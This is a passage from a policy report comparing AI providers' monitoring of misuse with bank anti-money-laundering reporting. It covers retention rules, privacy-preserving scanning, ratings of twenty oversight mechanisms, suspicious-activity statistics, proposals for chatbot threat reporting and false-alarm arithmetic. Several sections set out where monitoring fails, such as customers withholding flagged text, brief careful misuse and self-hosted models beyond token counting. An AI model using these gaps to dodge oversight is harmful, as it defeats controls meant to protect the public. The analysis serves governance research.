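A 30-day retention limit creates a smaller version of the same problem. In a campaign as long as Alibaba's, which ran from May to July, the provider would have deleted the earliest content before the campaign ended unless someone had already flagged it.

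Competition also affects retention rules. In August 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic called 30-day retention essential but acknowledged that the policy could hurt its business if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI announced an alternative that month. Anthropic had relaxed its rule by early September, after what Willing describes as pushback from businesses. Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of the models. Providers may soon stop keeping records that important customers dislike unless the law requires every provider to keep them.

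### Monitoring content without reading it

To keep monitoring such customers, both companies now use the systems described earlier, in which software scans content in storage the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, but the customer gets the full alert and can share the text to appeal or help an investigation.

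Willing reports that customers using Anthropic's version can store the data with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, use their own encryption keys and decide who reviews flagged activity. The Stack reports that they can also apply their own retention policies.

This arrangement works well when someone steals a customer's key, because the customer has the evidence and wants to find the thief, but much less well when the customer itself is under investigation. A dishonest customer could withhold the text that could prove its guilt. The provider could still cut off access based on the alert, but a regulator reviewing that decision would see only a category and a severity unless it had the power to demand the rest.

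Campaigns that span many customers are also harder to reconstruct if each customer holds its own content. The provider would have to rely more on payment details, timing and alerts, which it could still compare across accounts.

Another possibility is to classify the work without storing any text. Many large models use only some of their internal components for each request, and the choice of components roughly indicates whether a user wants code, facts or long reasoning. Ansari found no provider that offers these records to customers. He rates the method inadequate or only partly adequate against every kind of adversary to which it applies. Legitimate and malicious work of the same type, such as writing code for a bank and writing code to steal from one, would look much alike in the records.

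A government may need only totals for some purposes. Goemans and colleagues want ways to share statistics about model use without exposing individuals, so that governments can decide which defences to fund. For example, a monthly count of blocked requests about dangerous pathogens could show a trend without helping anyone find out who made a particular request.

Privacy law may limit all of these methods. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unsettled whether existing privacy laws allow monitoring as detailed as enforcement would need. For customers who rent hardware and run models themselves, Goemans and colleagues think monitoring content might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data even while a machine processes it.

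### What the reported cases leave out

The companies' reports on misuse are the best public evidence that monitoring detects it. Anthropic's two reports from 2026 suggest that different records reveal different kinds of misuse. Identity and timing linked the accounts used for distillation, but Anthropic said that detecting misuse of stolen credentials required closer monitoring of what the accounts were doing.

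Some of this misuse, including the use of the stolen API key and Alibaba's campaign, lasted for weeks. These cases don't show how long misuse typically lasts before a provider notices it, because the reports include only misuse that providers noticed. An attacker who made a few careful requests and stopped would not appear in the reports.

Company reports of misuse do not establish how common misuse is. A company that catches and describes 20 cases may have caught half of 40 or 5% of 400. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

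A provider could estimate how many misused accounts it misses by comparing its results with an independent search. If its own monitoring finds 40 misused accounts, an outside security company finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists, then the provider caught 12 of the company's 30, or 40%. The provider's 40 cases may therefore be about 40% of all misused accounts, which would put the total at about 100. The two searches together found 58, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

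Team Cymru gave providers the addresses of the relays it found, so the providers may already have the data for this comparison. The estimate would be too low if both searches tended to catch the same careless operators.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari assessed how ready these records, and the controls that depend on them, are for use in regulation. Of 27 candidates, he kept the 20 that were distinct and supported by both academic research and company documentation. Six monitor use, for example by counting tokens. Seven verify that records are true, so that a regulator doesn't have to rely on the provider's claims. The other seven enforce rules, for example through rate limits, output filters and suspending access.

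Ansari examined documents saved on 22 May 2026 from four vendors, covering Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI in detail and Amazon Bedrock more lightly. He searched for keywords to check that each claimed feature appeared in its source. He did not read every document in full; Amazon's user guide alone is about 4,800 pages long.

| Rating | Meaning | Number and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15, including token counts, account identity and rate limits |
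| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or expansion | 2: confirming that a model ran in secure hardware, and classifying work by the components it uses |
| Requires R&D | Key parts are missing and may take 5 to 10 years | 2: mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer, and a hardware certificate for each answer |
| Speculative | Nobody has a production version | 1: measuring the energy and cost of each request for governance purposes |

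A control rated "deployable" therefore has a commercial basis, but a regulator may not be able to rely on it. For example, reports of capability tests count as deployable because vendors offer tools that produce them, although outsiders have no independent proof that the results are genuine. The commercial basis can also disappear. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals platform, one of the products behind that rating, to shut down on 30 November 2026.

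A second rater, an engineer from outside the field, independently scored seven randomly chosen mechanisms. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two, where the engineer was more cautious. Ansari reports a weighted kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, and the weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The unweighted figure is 0.53, and changing a single rating would move the weighted figure by about 0.13. Seven items are enough to suggest that the scale is usable but not to establish that all 20 ratings are right.

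Nobody repeated Ansari's ratings of how well each mechanism resists an adversary, and at least one looks odd. He rates token counting inadequate against a deployer with few resources but partly adequate against one with more, where a deployer is whoever serves the model or builds it into a product. The broader pattern is more convincing. He rates 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against users with few resources, six against users with moderate resources and three against users with the resources of a state.

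Two of those three count tokens, and the third signs records of an AI agent's actions to make them hard to forge. None of them verifies who is behind an account, so a provider can count a foreign intelligence service's tokens accurately and still record them under the name of a shell company.

Ansari rates none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, and 17 of them inadequate, mainly because it can run models on its own infrastructure, where no outside provider counts tokens or filters answers. He looks instead to controls on hardware and on exports of chips and model weights.

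Rate limiting is one of the three exceptions, rated partly adequate. It is fully adequate only against users and deployers with few resources, partly adequate against stronger ones, and not applicable to the developers who train a model or the people who retrain it. Ansari reasons that even a state would have to use a commercial platform, and so be subject to its quotas, to operate at commercial scale. This seems generous, because a state with its own chips and a capable open-weight model could serve millions of people without sending any requests to a provider, and a supervisor would have no usage records to examine.

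## How banks monitor transactions, and with what results

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime so that criminals can spend them safely. Since 1970, a set of US laws known as the Bank Secrecy Act has required banks to keep records and file reports that help investigators. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Like most countries, the United States has a financial intelligence unit, a national office that collects such reports and makes them available to the police and other agencies, and FinCEN fills that role.

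### One customer's path through the system

Suppose a woman opens a bank account for her restaurant company. The bank takes the company's name, address and tax number and identifies the people who own and control it. She expects to deposit about $4,000 in cash a week. The bank then gives the company a risk rating. Handling cash raises the rating, while having a local owner and no foreign payments lowers it. The bank asks high-risk customers more questions and watches them more closely.

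Six months later she deposits $9,500 in cash every day for five days, then sends $45,000 to a trading company abroad. The bank's software raises an alert. It compares transactions with fixed rules, such as one for repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, and with the customer's own history.

An analyst checks the account for an ordinary explanation, such as a food festival for the cash or a new kitchen for the payment. If the records support one, the analyst closes the alert. Otherwise, the analyst opens a case, looks at related accounts and may ask the owner where the money came from. The bank then decides whether to file a suspicious activity report, which names the people and accounts and describes what happened.

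FinCEN adds the report to a database that 464 law enforcement, regulatory and security agencies can search. A detective already investigating the trading company might find it within a week, or nobody might ever open it. The bank often hears nothing more. It doesn't have to close the account after filing, and if the deposits continue, it may report the same customer again.

### What American banks must report

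A bank must report cash transactions by one customer that total more than $10,000 in a day. Deposits of $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another on the same day therefore count as $11,000. Filing a report doesn't mean the bank suspects the customer. Banks can exempt some customers, such as large listed companies.

The restaurant owner's deposits don't require a cash report, because no daily total exceeds $10,000. But splitting transactions to avoid the report is a crime called structuring, even if the money is legal. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the structuring accompanies another crime or is part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in a year. In 2019, after complaints from small businesses that had lost their savings, Congress barred the tax authorities from seizing money for structuring unless it came from an illegal source or someone had structured it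 to hide another crime.

Banks use judgement to decide when to file a suspicious activity report. The federal regulation, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, covers completed or attempted transactions totalling at least $5,000. A bank must report if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for the customer. In that last case, the bank must report only if it has examined the facts and found no reasonable explanation.

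The bank has 30 calendar days to file a report after it first detects facts that may justify one. If it has no suspect by then, it can take another 30 days to identify one, but it must file within 60 days of detection. For urgent matters, such as ongoing laundering, it must also telephone the authorities immediately. It keeps the report and the supporting documents for five years.

The law protects a bank from being sued by a customer for making a report or for not telling the customer about it. Neither the bank nor its staff may reveal that a report exists. If a court subpoenas one, the bank must refuse to produce it and inform FinCEN. The ban covers the report but not the underlying facts. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that five federal agencies confirmed in September 2026 that a bank may ask where a customer's money came from, or say that it has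 restricted an account because of possible fraud.

Banks and investigators can also share information under section 314 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Under part (a), police and other investigators can ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts or have handled transactions for a suspect. This lets investigators find accounts at banks that had never noticed anything wrong. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people or organisations, which produced 64,259 positive responses.

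Under part (b), registered institutions may share information with each other to identify laundering or terrorist activity. More than 7,200 had registered by fiscal 2025. About 65,500 suspicious activity reports that year mentioned such sharing, up from about 48,200 the year before, but still only 1.4% of the total. Participation is voluntary, so most reports probably still rely on one institution's information.

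### Banks that serve other banks

A bank checks its own customers, but payments between countries often pass through a bank that knows neither the sender nor the recipient. For example, an importer in Kenya might want to pay a supplier in Texas in dollars. The importer's bank has no American branch, so it uses correspondent banking: it keeps an account with a bank in New York, which makes the payment. The New York bank has checked the Kenyan bank but not the importer, so it has to rely on the Kenyan bank's checks.

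If a smaller Kenyan bank sends its customers' payments through the first bank's account, two banks rather than one separate the New York bank from the person paying. The New York bank protects itself mainly by examining how well the foreign bank checks its customers, which countries it serves and whether it lets other banks use the account. American law forbids accounts for shell banks, which have no physical presence anywhere, and requires closer checks on banks from certain countries.

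The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards that make this reliance more reasonable. It has 40 recommendations, on subjects from customer checks to confiscation, and its members evaluate each other's laws and how well those laws work. FATF can't fine a country, but it publishes two lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks elsewhere use them to decide how much checking a correspondent needs. In October 2026, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left the milder list, while Iran, North Korea and Burma stayed on the stricter one (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). FATF asks for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only for closer checks on Burma.

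In 2025 FATF also agreed a revised standard for the information about senders and recipients that travels with a payment (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Endorses New International Payments Standards*). Better information would help the New York bank check names against sanctions lists, but the bank still couldn't tell from it whether the importer's invoice was genuine.

### How much reporting, and how much use

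About 335,000 financial institutions and other filers report to FinCEN. The table gives their main reports for fiscal 2025.

| Report | Main trigger | Number filed |
|---|---|---|
| Currency transaction report | More than $10,000 in cash in a day | 21.5 million |
| Suspicious activity report | Suspicion, usually above a minimum value | 4.8 million |
| Foreign account report | Foreign accounts totalling more than $10,000 | 1.8 million |
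| Business cash report | A business receives more than $10,000 in cash | 420,400 |
| Border report | More than $10,000 in cash or similar instruments crosses the border | 132,400 |

Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million suspicious activity reports for the calendar year, of which banks and credit unions filed 2.2 million. A three-month difference in dates can't explain the gap, so the two sources probably count filings differently. Both show an increase.

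The best-known figures on how many alerts lead to reports come from *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks. In 2017, these institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or roughly one report for every 25 alerts. Among the institutions that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held for all 640,000 reports, there was about one inquiry for every 625 alerts.

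The survey may overstate the waste, because the banks that answered wanted lighter rules and investigators may use a report they find in FinCEN's database without ever contacting the bank. Europol, the EU's police agency, studied the authorities' use of reports in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) and found that investigators took up only about 10% of reports in the EU, a share that hadn't changed since 2006. In *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that law enforcement had accessed an even smaller share of cash reports, about 5% of those filed from 2014 to 2023. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from the early 1970s and would have been about $73,000 by 2023 if it had kept up with inflation.

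Investigators, however, say they rely on the reports. GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), and more than 72% said they had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. In FinCEN's own 2025 survey of about 1,400 users, 90% said the data helped them identify new leads. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make that survey less useful, since people who find the database helpful are probably more likely to respond.

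Case records are better evidence than opinions. In fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the cases opened by Internal Revenue Service criminal investigators had at least one Bank Secrecy Act report about the main suspect, but the reports may have added nothing to cases that the investigators would have opened anyway. A more useful figure is that 11.7% of their investigations began with a report, almost always a suspicious activity report. At the FBI, reports were linked to 38.8% of active investigations of complex financial crime and 15.1% of active investigations of international terrorism. The FBI also counted 2,795 convictions of people linked to reports, but doesn't show how many convictions depended on the reports.

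Reports can also be useful in bulk. Orrick (2026) summarises a FinCEN analysis of suspected human smuggling, in which banks and similar institutions filed about 3% of the reports, but those reports covered 61% of the suspicious money, about $3 billion. Money services businesses, such as money transfer firms, most often noticed that they could not verify any relationship between the sender and recipient. FinCEN can use such patterns to tell other institutions what to look for, and little of that value would show up in a count of searches.

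### What compliance costs and what criminals lose

The 19 institutions in the Bank Policy Institute's survey spent about $2.4 billion a year on compliance with these rules and with sanctions, and employed more than 14,000 people to do it. Among the 11 banks GAO examined for its 2020 report, compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Eleven banks can't represent the industry, but it makes sense that small banks would find the fixed costs of software and trained staff harder to bear.

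LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, estimated the worldwide cost of financial crime compliance at $206 billion in 2023. Survey estimates like this combine anti-money-laundering work with other duties, and banks would do some of this spending without any law, because they want to know who is borrowing from them and to stop fraud.

Governments seem to recover very little compared with these costs. Europol's *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) estimated that EU authorities froze or seized 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and ultimately confiscated 1.1%. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, Pol (2020) combined published estimates of criminal income, recoveries and compliance spending. He estimated that the controls take from criminals about $3 billion of some $3 trillion a year, or 0.1%, and that compliance costs more than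 100 times what the authorities recover.

Each of those quantities is uncertain. Estimates of criminals' income vary widely, and it is hard to decide which confiscations to credit to bank monitoring rather than to informants, wiretaps or ordinary police work. But Pol's criticism of the policy holds despite the uncertainty about total criminal income. If criminals made only $1 trillion a year, $3 billion would still be just 0.3% of it. Using the LexisNexis figure for costs instead of Pol's lowers the ratio from more than 100 to about 70.

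A better objection is that confiscation is the wrong measure, because the total seized leaves out other effects of monitoring. A drug dealer who avoids banks and stores cash in a warehouse may lose some of it to theft and can't easily buy a house with the rest. A gang that pays a launderer 10% of its income keeps less profit, although the government receives nothing. A bank's report may also help convict someone whose money is already gone, or identify an accomplice.

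This defence is plausible, but its supporters have little evidence of how large the effects are. Levi, Reuter and Halliday asked in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018) whether existing evaluations could show that the controls work, and found the data far too poor. Deterrence should raise the price of laundering, so a long record of launderers' fees would be a useful test, but researchers have only scattered figures from criminal cases. Pol's estimate is good evidence that the system takes little money from criminals, but weak evidence that crime would be no worse without it.

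Results are much better when a victim reports a theft quickly. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN's Rapid Response Program received reports of $362.6 million stolen through online fraud such as fake payment instructions. Foreign partners froze $182.2 million of it, about half, and returned $95.5 million to victims. These cases show how much recovery depends on reaching the money before the thief moves it again. A bank that takes its full 30 days to file a suspicious activity report is usually too late to do that. The cases don't show what monitoring can find by itself, because they begin with a known victim and a known payment.

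### Reporting to be safe

Banks have a strong reason to report too much. Suppose a report costs a bank $500 in staff time, while failing to report a launderer would cost it $100,000 in expected penalties. The bank saves money by filing whenever it thinks the chance of laundering is above 0.5%, even though up to 199 of every 200 customers at that level of suspicion would be honest. Because the bank has immunity, it doesn't have to weigh the harm a mistaken report might do to the customer.

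The penalties are often far above $100,000, while banks rarely pay anything for an unnecessary report. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025 in three cases, including one against TD Bank. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its second action against that firm. Bank of America then received a $1.2 billion fine, as Meizlish reported in *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine* (2026).

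Takáts argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that each unnecessary report makes the useful ones harder to find, so beyond a certain point higher fines give the authorities more reports but less information. The low share of reports used in Europe and the United States fits this theory but doesn't prove it, because investigators with small budgets would also ignore many good reports.

Rules can also make banks report transactions that nobody thinks are suspicious, as happens with cannabis. Many American states allow its sale, but federal law has long treated the proceeds as criminal, so banks file reports even on licensed shops. The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025) finds that about 80% of these reports only record that a transaction involved a cannabis business. In about 13%, the bank was ending its relationship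 with the customer.

### Closing the accounts of whole groups

A bank can avoid the work and the risk by refusing an entire type of customer, a practice called de-risking. If a money transfer firm brings in $5,000 a year in profit but takes $8,000 of an analyst's time, the bank loses money by keeping it, even if the firm has never done anything wrong. The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) identified profitability as the main reason for these decisions. It found that they most affected smaller money transfer firms, charities working in dangerous places, and foreign banks that send few payments.

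GAO surveyed banks near the Mexican border for *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) and estimated that 80% (plus or minus 11 points) had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because those customers attracted closer oversight. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) reports that the number of correspondent banks worldwide fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, while the value of cross-border payments rose. Mergers and low profits account for some of that decline, so it isn't a direct measure of de-risking.

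De-risking can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. A migrant worker who sends $200 home pays more if only one transfer firm still has a bank, and a charity may have to carry cash into a war zone. De-risking can also defeat the purpose of the controls, because banks have no record of payments made outside the banking system. A customer who loses an account can't find out whether a suspicious activity report was the reason, which makes an error very hard to challenge.

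### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have tried to get fewer, more useful reports. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking agencies told banks that they don't have to file a suspicious activity report on a transaction near $10,000 unless they have reason to suspect evasion, and that they don't have to document every decision not to file. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a broader reform that would let banks move staff and money from low-risk customers to high-risk ones (FinCEN, 2026). The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, under which its supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones.

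This should weaken the incentive to report defensively if examiners follow it. A bank that expects a fine for a single missed customer will keep reporting almost everything, whatever its written programme allows. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* reports FinCEN's claim that deregulation has saved $10 billion, but that figure doesn't show whether investigators have received better information.

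Account closures have also become a political issue. An executive order in August 2025 directed regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a reason to discourage banks from serving lawful customers, and to look for banks that had closed accounts over customers' politics or religion. The order does little for money-transfer firms that banks reject because monitoring them costs too much.

Some changes have increased reporting. Since 2025, FinCEN has required money services businesses in some areas along the southwest border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. The latest order runs until March 2027 but covers fewer places than before. But FinCEN dropped a plan to lower the threshold at which institutions must collect and pass on identifying information for cross-border payments, as Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports.

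The largest retreat is from requiring companies to report their owners. From January 2024, a new law required most small companies to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them, and domestic companies had filed about 15 million reports by March 2025. FinCEN then exempted domestic companies, made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and plans to delete the data it holds on Americans. Only some foreign companies must still report, and only about owners who aren't American. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) quotes an estimate of 11,667 such companies a year, compared with the 32 million the law was originally meant to cover.

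FinCEN defends the deletion on privacy and security grounds, which are reasonable concerns with a database of that size. But the deletion makes it harder to find out who owns a shell company, one of the most common tools for hiding money. In its evaluation published on 1 December 2026, FATF rated the United States "Low" on ownership transparency, as it had in 2016, and placed the country under enhanced follow-up. It rated nine of 11 performance areas high or substantial, including financial intelligence and asset recovery.

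Banks still have to identify the owners of companies that open accounts, so some of this information is held outside the government's database. That duty is also getting lighter, as a rule FinCEN proposed in November 2026 would make permanent an exemption from repeating the check each time an existing customer opens another account, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). The rule would also confirm that banks may ask for more information about owners when the risk justifies it.

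The European Union has moved towards more central control. Its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority began work in Frankfurt in July 2025 and will directly supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial groups from 2028. A common rulebook, including a €10,000 limit on cash payments to businesses, will apply from July 2027. These changes will give banks that operate in several countries less opportunity to benefit from the weakest national supervisor, which better alert software couldn't do.

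## Applying bank-style monitoring to AI services

Several writers and legislators want AI companies to report dangerous users much as banks report suspicious customers. BlueDot lists such reports among the checks companies could make on people who use models with hacking or biological abilities, and notes that no such scheme exists. The proposals differ on who would receive the reports and whether companies would have to look for dangerous users or only report those they happened to find.

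### Who proposes it, and in what form

*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, gives an early and detailed version of this idea. It considers two American laws as models. The federal law on child sexual abuse material requires online services to report any such material they detect to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but doesn't require them to search for it. The Bank Secrecy Act requires financial institutions to keep records whether or not anything looks wrong. The commentary concentrates on catastrophic misuse, such as making biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure, because monitoring for every kind of wrongdoing would intrude too far on privacy.

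Ansari compares three existing reporting systems with the supervision of inference and finds finance the closest. Banks, like AI providers, handle huge numbers of small events for customers they can identify, and the law already uses banks as intermediaries. He adds that the financial system copes with cross-border evasion only because countries built coordinating bodies, such as FATF and the Egmont Group (a network of financial intelligence units), and AI has no equivalent.

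The idea became a political issue after eight people died in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account months earlier. According to The Express Tribune, in February 2026 the Canadian government threatened to intervene after OpenAI revealed that it had banned the shooter without telling the authorities.

Canada's Bill C-34 is a cautious response. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, describes a new Digital Safety Commission that would issue guidelines on when online services should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) of a possible threat to someone's life or safety. When a user expresses an intention to hurt someone, chatbot companies would also have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to human help. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to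 information at risk*, an opinion piece, notes that companies would also have to disclose their criteria for passing chats to the RCMP, if they have any. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. The article nevertheless predicts that companies will treat the clause as encouragement to give police private conversations that would otherwise require a judge's approval.

The bill may change. On 5 November, Geist (2026) reported in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that a parliamentary committee had planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting mid-month, and that the bill left dozens of important issues to later regulations.

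The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* proposes firmer rules for the United States, under which chatbot providers would have to maintain, publish and follow a policy on violent threats. A person would review each case before the company referred it to the authorities, and the threat would have to be credible, specific and imminent. Companies could decide how to handle material that was worrying but not clearly illegal, and might direct some users to 988, the American crisis line. They would have no general duty to monitor conversations.

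### Matching the parts

| Part | In American banking | Nearest match in AI services | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | A person or company the bank has identified | The account holder | The account may belong to an app with thousands of unnamed users |
| Transaction | A deposit or payment | A request and its answer | Its meaning may depend on other requests |
| Threshold | More than $10,000 in cash in a day | A number of tokens or dollars | No amount separates harmful use from ordinary use |
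| Suspicion | Activity with no apparent lawful purpose | A classifier's alert, then a person's judgement | Honest users often ask the same questions |
| Report | A standard form with a legal deadline | A referral to the police | No general duty, form or deadline |
| Receiving authority | FinCEN | None | Police get referrals without a central office to sort them |
| Sharing between firms | A legal scheme for registered institutions | Informal exchanges of warnings | Companies have no common register of reported users |

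The customer is the easiest part to match, at least when someone has a direct account and has passed an identity check. When a user reaches the model through an app, the provider is like the New York bank that handles payments for a Kenyan bank's customers. The provider has to trust the app company's checks, but apps have no international standards like FATF's to make that trust reasonable.

The match between a payment and a prompt is much weaker. Money has one unit, so a bank can add Monday's deposit to Tuesday's and get a meaningful total. A payment also has an account at each end. When the restaurant owner in the previous section sends $45,000 abroad, an investigator can see which account received it and ask the next bank where it went.

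A prompt leaves no such trail. Suppose someone asks one company's chatbot how a water utility controls its pumps, then asks another company's chatbot to write a program for operating a computer remotely. The first request could come from an engineering student and the second from an IT department. Neither company's records point to the other, because the user carried the information between them. Adding up the tokens wouldn't help, since a long conversation about pumps isn't more suspicious than a short one.

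This also weakens the case for a reporting threshold, and the cheap network attack described earlier would fall below almost any threshold that ordinary businesses could tolerate. Ansari draws the lesson from finance that regulators adjust thresholds over time instead of fixing them in law, but the American cash threshold is a poor example of this because it has not changed in half a century.

AI companies also have a harder time than banks resolving suspicions. A bank that doubts a payment can ask to see the invoice, but a novelist who asks a chatbot about poison has no comparable document to show. Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that people constantly use violent language with chatbots to write crime fiction, play games or vent their frustration. Health professionals who assess threats consider the person's psychiatric and criminal history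 and access to weapons as well as their words, while AI companies usually have only the words.

Diab, a Canadian law professor, uses Tumbler Ridge as his example. Police had answered several mental-health calls at the shooter's home and seized firearms there, which the lawful owner petitioned to get back. Diab argues that OpenAI knew none of this from the chats alone and so was badly placed to predict an attack.

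This is a strong argument against making a company decide who is dangerous, but a weaker one against reporting. A financial intelligence unit exists to combine facts held by separate institutions, and a report might have led someone to look at the conversations OpenAI had alongside the context the police had. Nobody can know whether that would have changed the outcome, given how much the police already knew.

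### Where a report would go

A company that wanted to file a suspicion report about a user today would have no equivalent of FinCEN to send it to. The centre that receives reports of child abuse material covers only that crime. According to de Mello Barreto, American law lets companies tell the authorities about an immediate danger of death or serious injury but does not clearly require it.

The existing proposals only partly fill this gap. Canada's Commission would write guidelines, and the reports would go to the police. Some commentators suggested that an agency of trained threat assessors sort the reports first, as Canada's financial intelligence unit does with reports from banks. Diab accepts that this could reduce over-reporting, but objects that the agency would still depend on software scanning millions of private conversations. He prefers voluntary standards like those OpenAI agreed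 with the Canadian government in March, which included a direct line of contact with the RCMP and another review of past cases.

In the United States, Representative Nathaniel Moran has introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, the bill would give developers seven days to report incidents to the Commerce Department, which would pass the most serious ones to leaders in Congress. PYMNTS elsewhere summarises the bill as covering dangerous incidents involving a company's AI systems. That could include an attack by a user, but it is much narrower than requiring a company to report everyone it finds suspicious.

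A central office would be most useful for warning other companies, because, as de Mello Barreto notes, a banned user can move to another provider. An information-sharing scheme like the one for American banks could let the two chatbot companies in the water utility example discover that they shared a user, if at least one of them had become suspicious. Like shared lists of banned customers, the scheme would also spread mistakes.

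### False alarms among 1.2 billion users

Any scheme that searched for dangerous users would have to find very few people among very many. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, is planning serious harm. A detector that catches 99% of these planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would produce 1,188 true alerts and about 1.2 million false ones, so only about one alert in 1,000 would be genuine.

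If a share p of users are planning harm, and the detector flags a share s of them and a share f of the others, the share of alerts that are genuine is ps/(ps + (1 − p)f). In the example, raising s from 99% to 100% would find 12 more planners but would not reduce the number of false alerts. f would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in a million, for half the alerts to be genuine.

The example understates the number of false alarms because it assumes the detector judges each user only once. If it judged 100 conversations per user, with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm in each, it would wrongly flag about 9.5% of users, or 114 million people, at least once.

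Human review would help. At ten minutes per alert, the original 1.2 million alerts would take 200,000 hours, or about 110 people working for a year, which a large company could afford. If the reviewers dismissed 99% of the false alerts and kept 90% of the true ones, the authorities would receive about 1,070 reports on planners and 12,000 on innocent people. But reviewers would read the same text as the detector, usually without the context that Diab describes, so they might well repeat its mistakes.

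A company can also check a smaller group. The table applies the same detector to several groups and assumes, for illustration, that a quarter of all planners ask for access to a dangerous capability.

| Group monitored | Users | Planning harm | True alerts | False alerts | Genuine share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.2 billion | 1,200 | 1,188 | 1.2 million | 0.1% |
| A random sample | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 300 | 0.1% |
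| People who ask for the dangerous capability | 300,000 | 300 | 297 | 300 | 50% |
| The same group after vetting rejects 90% of planners | About 300,000 | 30 | 30 | 300 | 9% |

Monitoring a smaller group always produces fewer false alerts, but each alert is more likely to be genuine only if the group contains a higher proportion of planners. The random sample is as small as the group of applicants, yet its alerts are no more reliable than those from monitoring everyone. Good vetting lowers the proportion of planners, which makes the group safer but also makes each remaining alert less likely to be genuine.

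The detector would also make more mistakes with some groups, such as security professionals. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the honest applicants instead of 0.1%, the third row would have 15,000 false alerts and only 2% of alerts would be genuine. The company would have to compare each alert with the work the user had declared.

Monitoring only the applicants misses the other 900 planners. That is acceptable as long as classifiers and refusals keep ordinary accounts from using the dangerous capability. This approach doesn't work for threats of ordinary violence, such as the one in Tumbler Ridge, because someone planning a shooting doesn't need to apply for a special model.

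### A duty to report and a duty to search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, and police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. The amendment doesn't restrict a private company that searches its own systems for its own reasons. But a court can treat a company's search as the government's if the government encouraged it or took part in it enough.

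Federal appeals courts have used this distinction to uphold the law on child abuse material, which requires companies only to report what they find. In *United States v. Rosenow*, as de Mello Barreto explains, the Ninth Circuit held that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", since companies remain free not to look. A law that ordered AI companies to scan every conversation for signs of a crime couldn't rely on that argument.

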